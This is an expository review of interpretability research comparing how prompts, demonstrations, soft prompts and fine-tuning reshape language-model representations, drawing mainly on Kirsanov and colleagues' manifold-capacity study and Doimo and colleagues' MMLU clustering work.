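# The geometry of prompting: how prompts and weight updates adapt language models to tasks

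## Prompts, learned prompts and weight updates

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its output depends on the input text and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. People can adapt a model to a task by writing a prompt that describes the task, or by training the model further, which changes its weights. An intermediate method trains a few vectors that go in front of the input and leaves the weights unchanged. These methods can bring a model to similar accuracy on the same task. Researchers disagree about whether the model then does the task in the same way, and part of the disagreement is over what "the same way" means.

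*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) includes a sentence classification task with five emotion labels (Joy, Sadness, Fear, Anger and Surprise). For example, the sentence "Tomorrow's blood test results might reveal something I'm not prepared to handle" is labelled Fear. A language model can give a label only by continuing the text, so the prompt contains the sentence followed by "Category:", and the model's answer is whatever it rates most probable next. The answer counted as correct only if the model rated the right label above every other entry in its vocabulary. A model whose top guess was "Medical" was therefore marked wrong, even if it rated Fear far above the other four emotions.

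### Inside a transformer

Most of the models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which process text from left to right. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the computation as parallel streams, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The model looks up a starting vector for each token, and a stack of layers then adds to it. Llama 3.1 8B, which Kirsanov and colleagues used for their main experiments, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers.

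Every layer has two parts, attention and a small feedforward network (the MLP). Each part computes a new vector from the current one and adds it back. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a token's representation after any layer as the sum of its starting vector and everything the attention heads and MLPs have added so far.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It then takes the query of the current token and compares it with the key of every token up to that point:

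score = (query · key) / √dₖ

The dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the products", and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. If there are only two tokens, with scores 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The head multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, passes the sum through one more matrix and adds the output to the current token's vector. A layer has many such heads, each with its own matrices.

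The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero (in the textbook version) and multiplies the result by a second matrix. One token can therefore affect another only through attention, so a prompt affects the sentence after it only through its keys and values.

Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so their keys and values stay the same as the text grows. Software stores them in the KV cache and reuses them, so an instruction that precedes a thousand different sentences needs processing only once. For the sentence that follows, a prompt amounts to a fixed set of extra keys and values at every layer.

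After the final layer, the model uses only the last token's vector to predict the next token. The output layer takes the dot product of that vector with a stored vector for each vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the emotion task, the last token is the end of "Category:". Attention has to carry any sign of fear from the words about the blood test to that position, in a form that the output layer can convert into the word "Fear".

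### Six routes to the same task

| Route | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The input text, which now describes the task | All weights |
| Demonstrations | The input text, which now includes labelled examples | All weights |
| Soft prompt | A few trained vectors at the input, before the sentence | All weights and the sentence |
| Prefix-tuning | Trained keys and values at every layer, for a few added positions | All weights and the sentence |
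| Fine-tuning | The weights, potentially all of them | The input text |
| LoRA | Small matrices that add to chosen weight matrices | The original weights and the input text |

Kirsanov and colleagues wrote an instruction prompt that introduces a text classification task, lists the five categories and then gives the sentence to classify. Their demonstration prompt has no task description, only 1 to 40 other sentences with their labels, followed by the new sentence with its label left blank. Prompting with an instruction and no examples is usually called zero-shot prompting, and prompting with demonstrations is called few-shot prompting (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Both count as in-context learning, because the model adapts to the task from material in the prompt. Only the context and the representations that the model computes from it differ from an unprompted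 run.

A written prompt can use only the vectors of real tokens. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, removed that limit. They placed a short sequence of free vectors, called a soft prompt, before the input and trained only those vectors by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts numbers to reduce the error on training examples. They used encoder-decoder models, but the method carries over directly to decoder-only models. For the emotion task, Kirsanov and colleagues started every vector of the soft prompt as a copy of the vector for "Category" and trained on 500 labelled sentences. A soft prompt of five vectors has 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 trainable numbers, while the model's roughly 8 billion weights stay frozen. The trained vectors need not mean anything in English. When Lester and colleagues started prompts from label words,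 they could still find those words after training, but they could not otherwise interpret the result.

A soft prompt sets vectors only at the model's input, and the frozen layers compute all later activations. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) instead makes the prefix's activations trainable at every layer. Those activations are key-value pairs, so the method in effect uses gradient descent to fill part of the KV cache, with entries that real text might never produce. Li and Liang rank trainable vectors at every layer as the most expressive option, followed by trainable vectors at the input alone, and then real words. Their prefix for turning tables into sentences had about 250,000 parameters.

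Fine-tuning changes the model's weights instead of its input. For the emotion task, a developer would run the training sentences through the model, each ending in "Category:", and use gradient descent to adjust the weights until the correct labels became more probable. The model can then label a sentence without a description or examples in front of it. However, each task requires a separate copy of the whole model.

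LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, cuts that cost. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices A and B, whose product has the same shape as W. Where the layer used to compute xW from an input x, Jurafsky and Martin write the new version as

h = xW + xAB

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16,777,216 entries. If A and B are each 8 numbers wide on their thin sides, they have 65,536 entries to train in total, or 0.4 per cent of the number in W. The added term xAB can then vary along at most 8 directions, whatever the input is. After training, the developer can add AB into W, and the model runs exactly as fast as before.

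### Representations as points in a space

A list of two numbers gives the position of a point on a plane, and a list of 4,096 numbers gives the position of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. We can't draw that space, but the formulas for distance and angle are the same as in two dimensions. For example, if a = (1, 2), b = (2, 4) and c = (2, 1), the straight-line distance from a to b is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 and the distance from a to c is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, so c is closer to a than b is.

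Cosine similarity gives the opposite ranking. It divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on direction. For a and b the result is 10/10 = 1, because b is twice as long as a but points in the same direction. For a and c it is 4/5 = 0.8.

Cosine and straight-line distance can also give different results on real data, so a claim that two representations are close means little unless the measure is known. The textbook chapter *Embeddings* represents words by counts of the words that occur near them. "Digital" has a cosine of 0.996 with "information" and only 0.018 with "cherry". Yet in straight-line distance "digital" is closer to "cherry" (about 2,400) than to "information" (about 2,800), because the counts for "information" are much larger.

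In the emotion task, a researcher can run 500 test sentences through the model and record one vector per sentence at some layer, which gives 500 points, 100 for each label. The 100 Fear points form a cloud, which Kirsanov and colleagues call a category manifold. These clouds can vary in width and in how much they overlap. Manifold capacity measures how easily flat boundaries can separate them. Changing the prompt in front of the same sentences may change the clouds' shape or position, so researchers can use geometry to study how prompts work.

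### What "the same mechanism" can mean

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish functional similarity, which compares networks' outputs, from representational similarity, which compares their intermediate activations. Two systems can also be similar in a causal sense. They share a mechanism if the same components produce the result in both.

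Causal claims need interventions, such as ablation and patching. In ablation, a researcher switches a component off and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Patching copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. In the course notes *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) distinguishes evidence from patching and evidence from probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's representations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

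Identical answers are weak evidence of a shared process. *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II* (Mueller, 2026) describes a sentiment classifier that correctly labels "The movie was great" and "I hated it" using a list of keywords, each with a label attached. A language model could give the same two answers by a different process. One could object that the two systems do not agree in function, only on the sentences tested, since "It was not great" would soon expose the keyword list.

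That objection fails for a construction in *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025), where agreement holds for every possible input. The paper studies networks with two linear layers. Inserting any invertible matrix Q after the first layer and its inverse before the second changes the hidden representation but not the output, because the two matrices cancel. To see how much the hidden representation can differ, suppose the input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) and the desired output is their sum.

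- Network A has one hidden unit that holds x₁ and another that holds x₂, and its output layer adds them.
- Network B has one hidden unit that holds x₁ + x₂ and another that holds x₂, and its output layer copies the first and ignores the second.

Both networks always return x₁ + x₂, but the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce hidden vectors with a cosine of 0 in network A and 0.71 in network B. Their causal structure also differs. Switching off the second hidden unit removes x₂ from network A's output but doesn't change network B's. Two networks can also have identical hidden representations but different outputs, if they share the first layer and differ in the second.

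Whether two representations are the same is partly a matter of convention. Rotating a whole cloud of points preserves every distance and angle within it, so many measures treat the rotated cloud as the same. Klabunde and colleagues explain that some measures disregard every invertible linear transformation. By that standard, networks A and B have equivalent representations after all.

### Three views of task adaptation

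Kirsanov and colleagues argue that instructions, demonstrations and soft prompts can reach comparable accuracy through different internal mechanisms. They base this claim, which concerns the model's representations, on the geometry of category manifolds.

Others treat a prompt as equivalent to a weight update. Kirsanov and colleagues cite von Oswald and colleagues (2023) and Akyürek and colleagues (2023) as linking in-context learning to gradient descent. On this view, the effect of demonstrations on a model's answer resembles the effect of a round of training on the same examples. The most explicit version is a theorem that gives, under stated assumptions, a weight change that would replace the prompt. The equivalence is primarily functional, meaning that the model with altered weights and no prompt gives the same output as the original model with the prompt.

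The remaining view is that prompts and weight updates both teach the model little and instead select an ability it already has from pretraining, its long initial training on general text. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the in-context half of this idea to Pan and colleagues (2023) and Hendel and colleagues (2023). The natural evidence for it comes from causal experiments, such as taking a task vector from a model that is performing a task in context and inserting it into a run without the examples. This view doesn't strictly exclude the other two. A prompt could produce the same outputs as some weight update and still arrange the five emotion clouds differently, while the same attention heads perform the task in both cases.

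## How instructions, demonstrations and learned prompts change representations

Much of the evidence that prompts with similar accuracy work differently inside a model comes from one study by Kirsanov and colleagues. They put instructions, demonstrations or soft prompts before the same sentences and compared the resulting category manifolds. They did not change the model's weights, so the comparison does not cover fine-tuning.

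### Sentences with three labels each

Kirsanov and colleagues found no existing dataset with enough sentences that a model could sort in several unrelated ways, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model, write them. Each sentence has one of five emotions, one of five topics and one of five intents. The sentence about blood test results, for example, is labeled Fear, Health and Literal. They told Claude not to name the emotion or use a close synonym, which makes it harder to classify a sentence from a single keyword. The demonstrations came from the same 500 sentences used to train the soft prompts. The topics and intents are as evenly balanced as the emotions.

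To check the results from synthetic text, they repeated the main single-task experiments on two public datasets, AG News, which contains news items in four categories, and TREC, which contains questions grouped by the kind of answer they call for. They also repeated experiments on a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B were both base models, with no extra training in following instructions.

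For every test sentence, the researchers recorded two vectors at each layer. The sentence representation is the average of the vectors for the sentence's own tokens, so the prompt's tokens can affect it only through attention. The last-token representation is the vector at the end of "Category:", from which the model predicts its answer. A change in the sentence representation means the prompt affected how the model processes the sentence itself, while a change in only the last-token representation means it affected how the model collects information for the answer. The baseline input was just the sentence between the labels "Text:" and "Category:".

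### Measuring separability

The obvious test is whether a flat boundary can put all the Fear sentences on one side and all the other sentences on the other. But with only 500 points in a 4,096-dimensional space, such a boundary almost always exists, even for random labels. Manifold capacity makes the test harder by reducing the number of dimensions:

1. Choose one category and mark its sentences +1 and all other sentences −1.
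2. Multiply every vector by the same matrix of random numbers, which leaves D numbers per sentence.
3. Check whether any flat boundary through the origin separates the +1 points from the −1 points.
4. Repeat with other random matrices, other categories and other values of D.

The share of successful separations rises from 0 to 1 as D grows. Somewhere in between lies the critical dimension, D*. Kirsanov and colleagues place it at the curve's inflection point. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, describe it more simply as the smallest D at which at least half of the attempts succeed. For P categories,

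capacity = P / D*

If five categories have a critical dimension of 20, their capacity is 5/20 = 0.25. If a different prompt makes the clouds easier to separate and lowers the critical dimension to 10, the capacity rises to 0.5. For comparison, 500 points scattered evenly around the origin, with no grouping by label, would have a critical dimension of about 250 and a capacity of 0.02.

Capacity depends partly on how many directions each cloud spreads in. Kirsanov and colleagues estimated this number with the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of a cloud along its principal axes (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix), then

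participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + ...)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + ...)

For eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2. The cloud counts as two-dimensional because it extends unevenly in its three directions. Eigenvalues of 2, 2 and 2 have the same total but give 36/12 = 3.

The size of the clouds also affects capacity. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give an approximate formula, capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D, where D is an effective dimension and R is the spread of a cloud relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. With D = 10, a cloud with R = 1 has a capacity of 0.2, and one with R = 0.5 has a capacity of 0.5. Kirsanov and colleagues used a simpler radius, the largest distance between any two points in the cloud. This radius is easier to picture but a worse guide to separability, because doubling every vector in the model would double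 it without changing the capacity.

Finally, capacity depends on correlation structure, which is Kirsanov and colleagues' term for how the clouds lie relative to each other and to the origin. They measured whether different clouds stretch in the same directions, and whether each cloud stretches along the line from the origin to its centre. Capacity can therefore change even if every cloud keeps its size and shape.

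### Separable categories and wrong answers

High capacity means that some linear classifier could easily sort the sentences. But the model has only one such classifier, its output layer, which may not fit the clouds. Readout alignment is how well that layer fits them.

Suppose a model's final vectors have only two numbers. Fear sentences give (2, 1) and Joy sentences give (2, −1), so the second number separates them perfectly. The output layer stores (0, 1) for "Fear", (0, −1) for "Joy" and (1, 0) for "Medical". A Fear sentence then scores 1 for "Fear", −1 for "Joy" and 2 for "Medical", so the model answers "Medical". It gives the same answer for a Joy sentence, so its accuracy is zero even though the two categories are perfectly separated. Now suppose a prompt subtracts 2 from the first number of every vector. The scores for a Fear sentence become 1, −1 and 0, and the model gets every sentence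 right, although the two categories are as far apart as before.

The output layer can also fail in a way that no such shift can fix. If it stored (1, 0) for "Fear" and (0.5, 0) for "Joy", the labels would differ only in the first number, while the sentences differ only in the second, so the model would always give both kinds of sentence the same answer.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) turned this distinction into a theorem in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*. For a task with two labels, accuracy can't exceed the share of sentences that the best flat boundary classifies correctly, because the output layer's choice of the label with the higher dot product is itself a flat boundary. Accuracy reaches this limit if the two labels' stored vectors differ along the direction that best separates the sentences, and if no other word scores higher than both labels.

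### Results for the three kinds of prompt

Kirsanov and colleagues found different patterns for the three kinds of prompt in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompt | Capacity of sentence representations | Capacity of last-token representations |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Little change | Higher than baseline from about layer 8 |
| Demonstrations | Higher in early and middle layers | Highest of the three |
| Soft prompt | No early rise, changes only in later layers | Higher than with an instruction, but only in later layers |

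The instruction gave higher accuracy than five or fewer demonstrations, although even a couple of demonstrations gave a higher last-token capacity. With more than five demonstrations, accuracy exceeded that of the instruction but soon levelled off. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the instruction worked well because it produced good readout alignment, while a few demonstrations produced well-separated clouds that the output layer used badly.

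### Instructions and the last token

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, examined the last token more closely and added a causal test. They asked six models two questions about the same texts or images, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They looked for a single mathematical rule that turns the last-token vectors under the first question into those under the second. To test a rule, they ran the model with the first question, replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the transformed version and let the model continue. They tested each rule only on items they hadn't used to fit it.

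They tried five rules of increasing flexibility:

- adding the same vector to every item
- also rotating and uniformly rescaling the whole cloud
- also stretching each axis by its own amount
- any affine map, which can mix dimensions freely
- a small neural network

Adding a single vector explained the largest share of the change and by itself steered the model's answers substantially towards the second question. The affine map was the first to come close to restoring the arrangement of categories that the second question produces, and it also improved the answers. The neural network added little beyond the affine map.

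This result may explain why an instruction can beat a few demonstrations despite lower capacity. Adding the same vector to every item leaves all the distances between items unchanged, so it doesn't make the clouds more compact or push them apart, but in the two-number example above it raised accuracy from zero to 100 per cent. However, Cheng and Kriegeskorte did not test demonstrations or soft prompts, so they can't show whether instructions rely on such a shift more than other prompts do.

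Their work also leaves open whether instructions change the sentence representation, because they recorded only the last token. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, studied averaged vectors with 26 templates. Some templates were about the task, some were about a different task and some were lists of random words. They trained a classifier on the resulting vectors and expected relevant instructions to help it most, but found no consistent advantage. In some cases, random words improved the classifier and a relevant instruction made it worse.

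This agrees with the small effect of instructions on sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, but the support is weak. The models tested were BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are much smaller and older, and Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy note that these models may not have had enough pretraining to benefit from prompts at all. Most of their averages also included the template's words.

### Demonstrations and the sentence

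Demonstrations changed the sentence representations themselves. Capacity rose in the early and middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with a peak around layer 12. The clouds of representations had fewer effective dimensions, and their arrangement made them easier to separate.

Kirsanov and colleagues labeled the demonstrations with the normal words, with letters, or with the normal words consistently shuffled, so that every Joy sentence might carry the label "Anger". The sentence representations hardly differed between the three. The researchers conclude that the example sentences matter more at this stage than the mapping from sentences to labels.

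The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because all three schemes group the same sentences together and differ only in the names of the groups. A model could learn from any of them that the task is about emotion. Showing that the labels don't matter would require demonstrations with randomly assigned labels, or example sentences without labels. The results for unrelated tasks, described below, suggest that the grouping has some effect.

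Yang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the model separates the categories even without demonstrations, and that demonstrations mainly help the output layer use this separation. They tested seven models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, mostly using eight demonstrations, and recorded the last token's representation. Their baseline prompt was a sentence followed by a cue such as "Sentiment:", with no description of the task. Demonstrations raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points in Llama 2 70B, but separability was nearly the same with and without them. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24 also left separability almost unchanged, while alignment steadily improved.

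The two groups used different measures, which may explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on some of the vectors and reported its accuracy on the rest. Such a classifier can be almost as accurate as possible in both conditions, even if the categories would stay separable in far fewer dimensions in one condition than in the other.

In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) observed this kind of divergence directly as a model worked through nested logical expressions step by step. The capacity for a given step's answer (true or false) rose sharply just before the model wrote that answer and fell soon afterwards, but a trained classifier could still recover the answer long after that. The information was present throughout but easily separable only briefly. Demonstrations could therefore raise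 capacity, as Kirsanov and colleagues found, without changing a classifier's accuracy much.

Both groups agree that demonstrations improve readout alignment. According to Yang and colleagues, the clouds align with the labels' stored vectors late, after separability has risen in the early layers and leveled off. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reports the same sequence on three datasets, including AG News and TREC.

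Yang and colleagues also linked the two stages to particular attention heads. Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one. Induction heads look for earlier occurrences of the current token and attend to what came next, so at the final "Answer:" they attend to the labels in the demonstrations. The researchers switched off the 10 per cent of heads that fitted each description best and measured the effect:

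| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Main effect on geometry |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | None |
| Random heads | 79.1% | Negligible |
| Previous-token heads | 33.1% | Lower separability |
| Induction heads | 2.5% | Lower alignment |

The last row shows a severe readout failure. Without induction heads, the categories remained about as separable as before, but the model almost never produced the right label.

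### Letters and shuffled labels

Changing the labels had little effect on sentence representations but a large effect on answers. When letters replaced emotion words, the model needed more demonstrations to reach good accuracy. Its last-token capacity was also much lower, and Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that this is why it needed more. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test with symbols such as @ and # and traced the loss of accuracy to weaker alignment. The two groups measured different things, so both explanations could be right.

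Shuffled labels caused a more complete failure. If the demonstrations consistently label joyful sentences "Anger", for example, a model that learned the new rule would score well on the shuffled labels, and one that ignored it would score well on the original labels. Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both, although its last-token capacity was about as high as with normal labels. Kirsanov and colleagues infer that the representation was intact but the output layer failed to use it.

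However, capacity cannot show whether the model learned the new rule. It depends only on which sentences are grouped together, and shuffling the label names doesn't change the groups. A model that followed the shuffled rule perfectly could therefore have the same capacity as one that ignored it. The measurement does rule out the explanation that contradictory labels made the model mix up the emotions themselves.

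Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found similar behaviour in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. On AG News, the model classified 76.0 per cent of items correctly with no demonstrations and 85.6 per cent with eight normal ones. With eight demonstrations whose labels had been systematically changed, it gave the original label for 43.9 per cent of items, the changed label for 20.8 per cent, and neither for about a third. On SST-2, a set of film reviews with only two labels, the split was 47.4 to 52.6 per cent.

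This failure may depend on scale. Krishna Kumar tested models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using at most eight demonstrations, and cites earlier work in which much larger models learned to follow flipped labels.

### Same capacity, different accuracy

Few-shot accuracy depends on which examples the prompt contains. Kirsanov and colleagues drew many random sets of five demonstrations and found that accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6. A model can score below the 0.2 expected from random guessing among the five emotions because any answer outside those five labels counts as wrong.

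Last-token capacity at the final layer barely changed across these runs, and even in the worst run it was well above the capacity with an instruction. The five best and five worst runs had nearly identical capacity at every layer. Apparently, a bad set of examples left the emotions as separable as a good set did, and the difference in performance arose in the readout.

This is an inference by elimination. Kirsanov and colleagues did not measure readout alignment separately, and they suggest that future work train an independent classifier and compare it with the output layer. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) had already made a similar comparison. Its method, Hidden Calibration, averages the last-layer vectors of some labelled examples in each category to get a central point for that category. It then gives each new sentence the label of the nearest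 central point, ignoring the model's own answer. Across 6 models and 10 datasets, it beat methods that rely on the probabilities of label words by about 20 to 50 per cent. The final representation thus contained information that would have supported better answers, but the usual readout did not use it.

*Two Speeds of Learning* applies the same idea to networks during training. It directly measures how poor a network's readout is by the gap between the accuracy of a well-fitted linear classifier and the network's own accuracy. Measuring this gap in the five-demonstration runs would settle the question more firmly than capacity can.

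Another geometric measure was also a poor guide to few-shot accuracy. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharply the path of Gemma 2 27B's representations turns from one token to the next. In one task, the text was a random walk through a grid of words, and the model had to work out which words were neighbours. As the text grew longer, the path became straighter and the predictions improved along with it. In few-shot tasks, the path straightened only in some parts of the text, such as the repeated question-and-answer template, and the change didn't correlate with success. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models use different strategies for different kinds of context, and that only some of these strategies straighten the path.

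### Prompting for one task and measuring another

Because every synthetic sentence has three labels, Kirsanov and colleagues could prompt for one task and measure how separable the classes of another were. For example, they could give demonstrations labelled by topic and group the test sentences by emotion. The three tasks give nine combinations of prompt and grouping, and the prompt matches the grouping in three of them.

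At the sentence level, demonstrations made the emotions more separable whether the examples were labelled by emotion or by topic. The pattern across layers was similar, although emotion labels helped more. Seeing sentences of the same general kind seems to improve the model's representation of several of their features at once. The example sentences came from the same pool in both cases, so the extra benefit from matching labels must come from something other than the sentences themselves.

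At the last token, the tasks interfered with each other. More topic demonstrations still made the emotions more separable in the earlier layers, but each additional one made them less separable in the later layers. Matching demonstrations increased capacity from layer 12 to the last layer. Kirsanov and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which irrelevant features become less separable as the model prepares its answer.

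The change was in how the clouds lay relative to their own centres, not in the size or shape of individual clouds. Their dimension fell with more demonstrations whether or not the task matched. Chun and colleagues found a related pattern over time, in which capacity was high for the steps the model was currently using and low for the rest.

### Soft prompts

Kirsanov and colleagues trained soft prompts of 1 to 20 vectors for each of the three tasks. Length made no significant difference, and soft prompts of every length scored higher than demonstrations.

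Soft prompts changed representations in the later layers, without the early rise in sentence-representation capacity that demonstrations produced around layer 12. At the last token, capacity for the trained task increased during training and ended between the levels for an instruction and for demonstrations. Soft prompts also interfered more with other tasks. A soft prompt for one task sharply reduced last-token capacity for the other two, by more than demonstrations did, and also lowered their capacity in the later layers of the sentence representation.

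Soft prompts had the highest accuracy without the highest capacity, which again points to readout alignment. This result also shows that good performance does not require the early reorganisation of sentences. Demonstrations may cause that reorganisation simply because they contain other sentences, whether or not it contributes much to the answer. Kirsanov and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that soft prompts and natural-language prompts work through fundamentally different internal mechanisms.

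### Does the comparison isolate the method?

The soft prompts were trained on 500 labelled sentences, each used 30 times, whereas a demonstration prompt contained at most 40 sentences, each read once. The soft prompts were also more accurate. Any difference between the two could therefore reflect the amount of training or the accuracy rather than the method.

The difference in the amount of task-specific data matters most for interpreting interference. Demonstrations for one task reduced late-layer capacity for the others, and the reduction grew with the number of examples. Soft prompts reduced it further. Gradient training may be the cause, as Kirsanov and colleagues believe, but the additional task-specific data could also explain the result. Training a soft prompt on the same 40 sentences would help to separate the two explanations. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy would also help,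 and may be possible with the existing data because the researchers recorded 50 stages of each training run.

The missing early peak is harder to attribute to the amount of data, since soft prompts were trained on more data and produced less change. The content of the context is a likelier explanation. With forty demonstrations, the test sentence's tokens can attend to hundreds of earlier tokens, all from similar sentences, whereas a soft prompt provides at most 20 vectors, trained only to make the correct label more probable. Placing unlabelled sentences before the test sentence would show how much of the early peak comes from the presence of those sentences alone.

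The small number of categories is another limitation. The theory behind manifold capacity describes the limit of very many points and categories, where the share of successful separations jumps from 0 to 1 at the critical dimension. With four or five categories, the change is gradual and D* is an approximation. There are also only four or five ways to separate one category from the rest. Kirsanov and colleagues reduce the risk of a chance result by using several tasks and two models, but the paper's geometric curves for soft prompts all come from Llama 3.1 8B.

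In later studies, Cheng and Kriegeskorte confirmed that changes at the last token matter for how models follow instructions, and Yang and colleagues confirmed that readout alignment is important for demonstrations. Neither group tested soft prompts, so the three-way contrast still depends on the original experiments.

We also can't infer how fine-tuning changes representations from results on soft prompts, even though gradient descent produces both. Soft prompts show no early peak, but fine-tuning can alter the early layers themselves, so it might still produce one. Finding out requires comparing few-shot prompting and fine-tuning directly in the same model.

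## How few-shot prompting and fine-tuning differ inside the same model

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compares few-shot prompting with fine-tuning in six models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion, and Mistral 7B. The task is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, such as physics, philosophy and jurisprudence. The model answers each question with the letter A, B, C or D.

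The researchers ran each model on 9,181 questions without demonstrations, with one, two or five demonstrations, and without demonstrations after LoRA fine-tuning. The fine-tuning used 1,065 or 1,439 questions, depending on the model, and was meant to roughly match the accuracy reached with five demonstrations. Llama 3 8B got 62.1 per cent of test questions right without demonstrations, 65.1 per cent with five and 64.8 per cent after fine-tuning. The last two scores are so close that accuracy can't explain the differences between the two methods in that model.

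Every MMLU question has a subject and an answer letter, so the researchers could check which of the two organises the representations at each layer. They clustered the questions by the last token's vector, without using any labels, and then compared the clusters with the subjects and the letters.

### Intrinsic dimension, density peaks and the Adjusted Rand Index

The clustering method needs an estimate of the cloud's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point and stay inside the cloud. The intrinsic dimension can be lower than the participation ratio when the cloud is curved. Points spread evenly around a circle have a participation ratio of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone gives each point's position.

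Distances between neighbours reveal this number. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, so a ball that holds twice as many points has a radius about 2^(1/d) times as large. Doimo and colleagues therefore compared each question's distances to its 16th and 32nd nearest neighbours:

distance to 32nd neighbour / distance to 16th neighbour ≈ 2^(1/d)

The ratio is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.05 in 14 dimensions. The estimate is the dimension d that best fits the ratios for all the questions.

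Density-peak clustering then looks for places where the points crowd together:

1. Estimate the density around each point from the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour and the intrinsic dimension.
2. Mark a point as a peak if it is denser than all its near neighbours and is not a near neighbour of any denser point.
3. Put every other point in the same cluster as its nearest denser neighbour.
4. Merge two clusters if a peak does not rise significantly above the border between them.

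Suppose six questions lie on a line at positions 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, and the method uses two neighbours instead of 16. The point at 2 has both neighbours at distance 1, while the points at 1 and 3 each have their second neighbour at distance 2. The point at 2 therefore has twice their density, so it becomes a peak and they join its cluster. The same happens around 12, which gives two clusters of three.

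Now suppose the first four questions are about physics and the last two are about law, so the physics question at 11 is in the wrong cluster. The Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) measures how well the clusters match the subjects by looking at pairs of questions. A pair counts as an agreement if the two questions share both a cluster and a subject, or share neither. Here 10 of the 15 pairs agree. Random clusters of the same sizes would give 7.6 agreements on average, so

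ARI = (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6) ≈ 0.32

An ARI of 1 means a perfect match, and random clusters average 0.

### Subjects in early layers, answers in late layers

Doimo and colleagues found that demonstrations and fine-tuning changed different halves of Llama 3 8B:

| Measure | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak intrinsic dimension | 14 | 16.5 | 21 |
| ARI of early clusters with subjects | Below 0.27 | 0.82 | Much lower than with five demonstrations |
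| ARI of late clusters with answers | Low, because clusters mix the letters | Below 0.05 | About 0.25 |

With five demonstrations, the model's fourth layer had 77 clusters, and in 75 of them more than 80 per cent of the questions came from one subject. Clusters for related subjects, such as medicine and biology, were close together. Without demonstrations, or after fine-tuning, the early layers had fewer than 40 clusters, and some contained questions from many subjects.

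In all three conditions, the arrangement changed abruptly around layer 17, just after the peak in intrinsic dimension, and the number of clusters fell to between 10 and 20. After fine-tuning, four or five large clusters held more than 70 per cent of the questions in layers 20 to 30, and over 90 per cent of the questions in each had the same answer letter. With five demonstrations, a single cluster held 70 per cent of the questions in the last layers.

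An ARI of 0.25 seems low for clusters this pure. However, the paper links these scores to test accuracy, which suggests that the comparison was with the correct letters (one caption refers to the predicted letters instead). A model that is often wrong can't match the correct letters perfectly, even if its clusters match its own answers exactly. With four equally common letters and evenly spread errors, the highest ARI that such clusters could reach at accuracy p is

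((4p − 1) / 3)²

At 65 per cent accuracy, this limit is about 0.28. The fine-tuned model was close to it, while the model with demonstrations was far below it despite equal accuracy.

Some of the clustering by subject may reflect shared text rather than a better representation of the question. The demonstrations came from a pool of only five per subject, so with five demonstrations, two physics questions would follow the same examples, perhaps in a different order. The last token can attend to those examples. Drawing demonstrations from a larger pool would test whether this contributes to the clustering. Kirsanov and colleagues did find early changes in the test sentence's own tokens, so the effect of demonstrations on early layers probably isn't limited to the last token.

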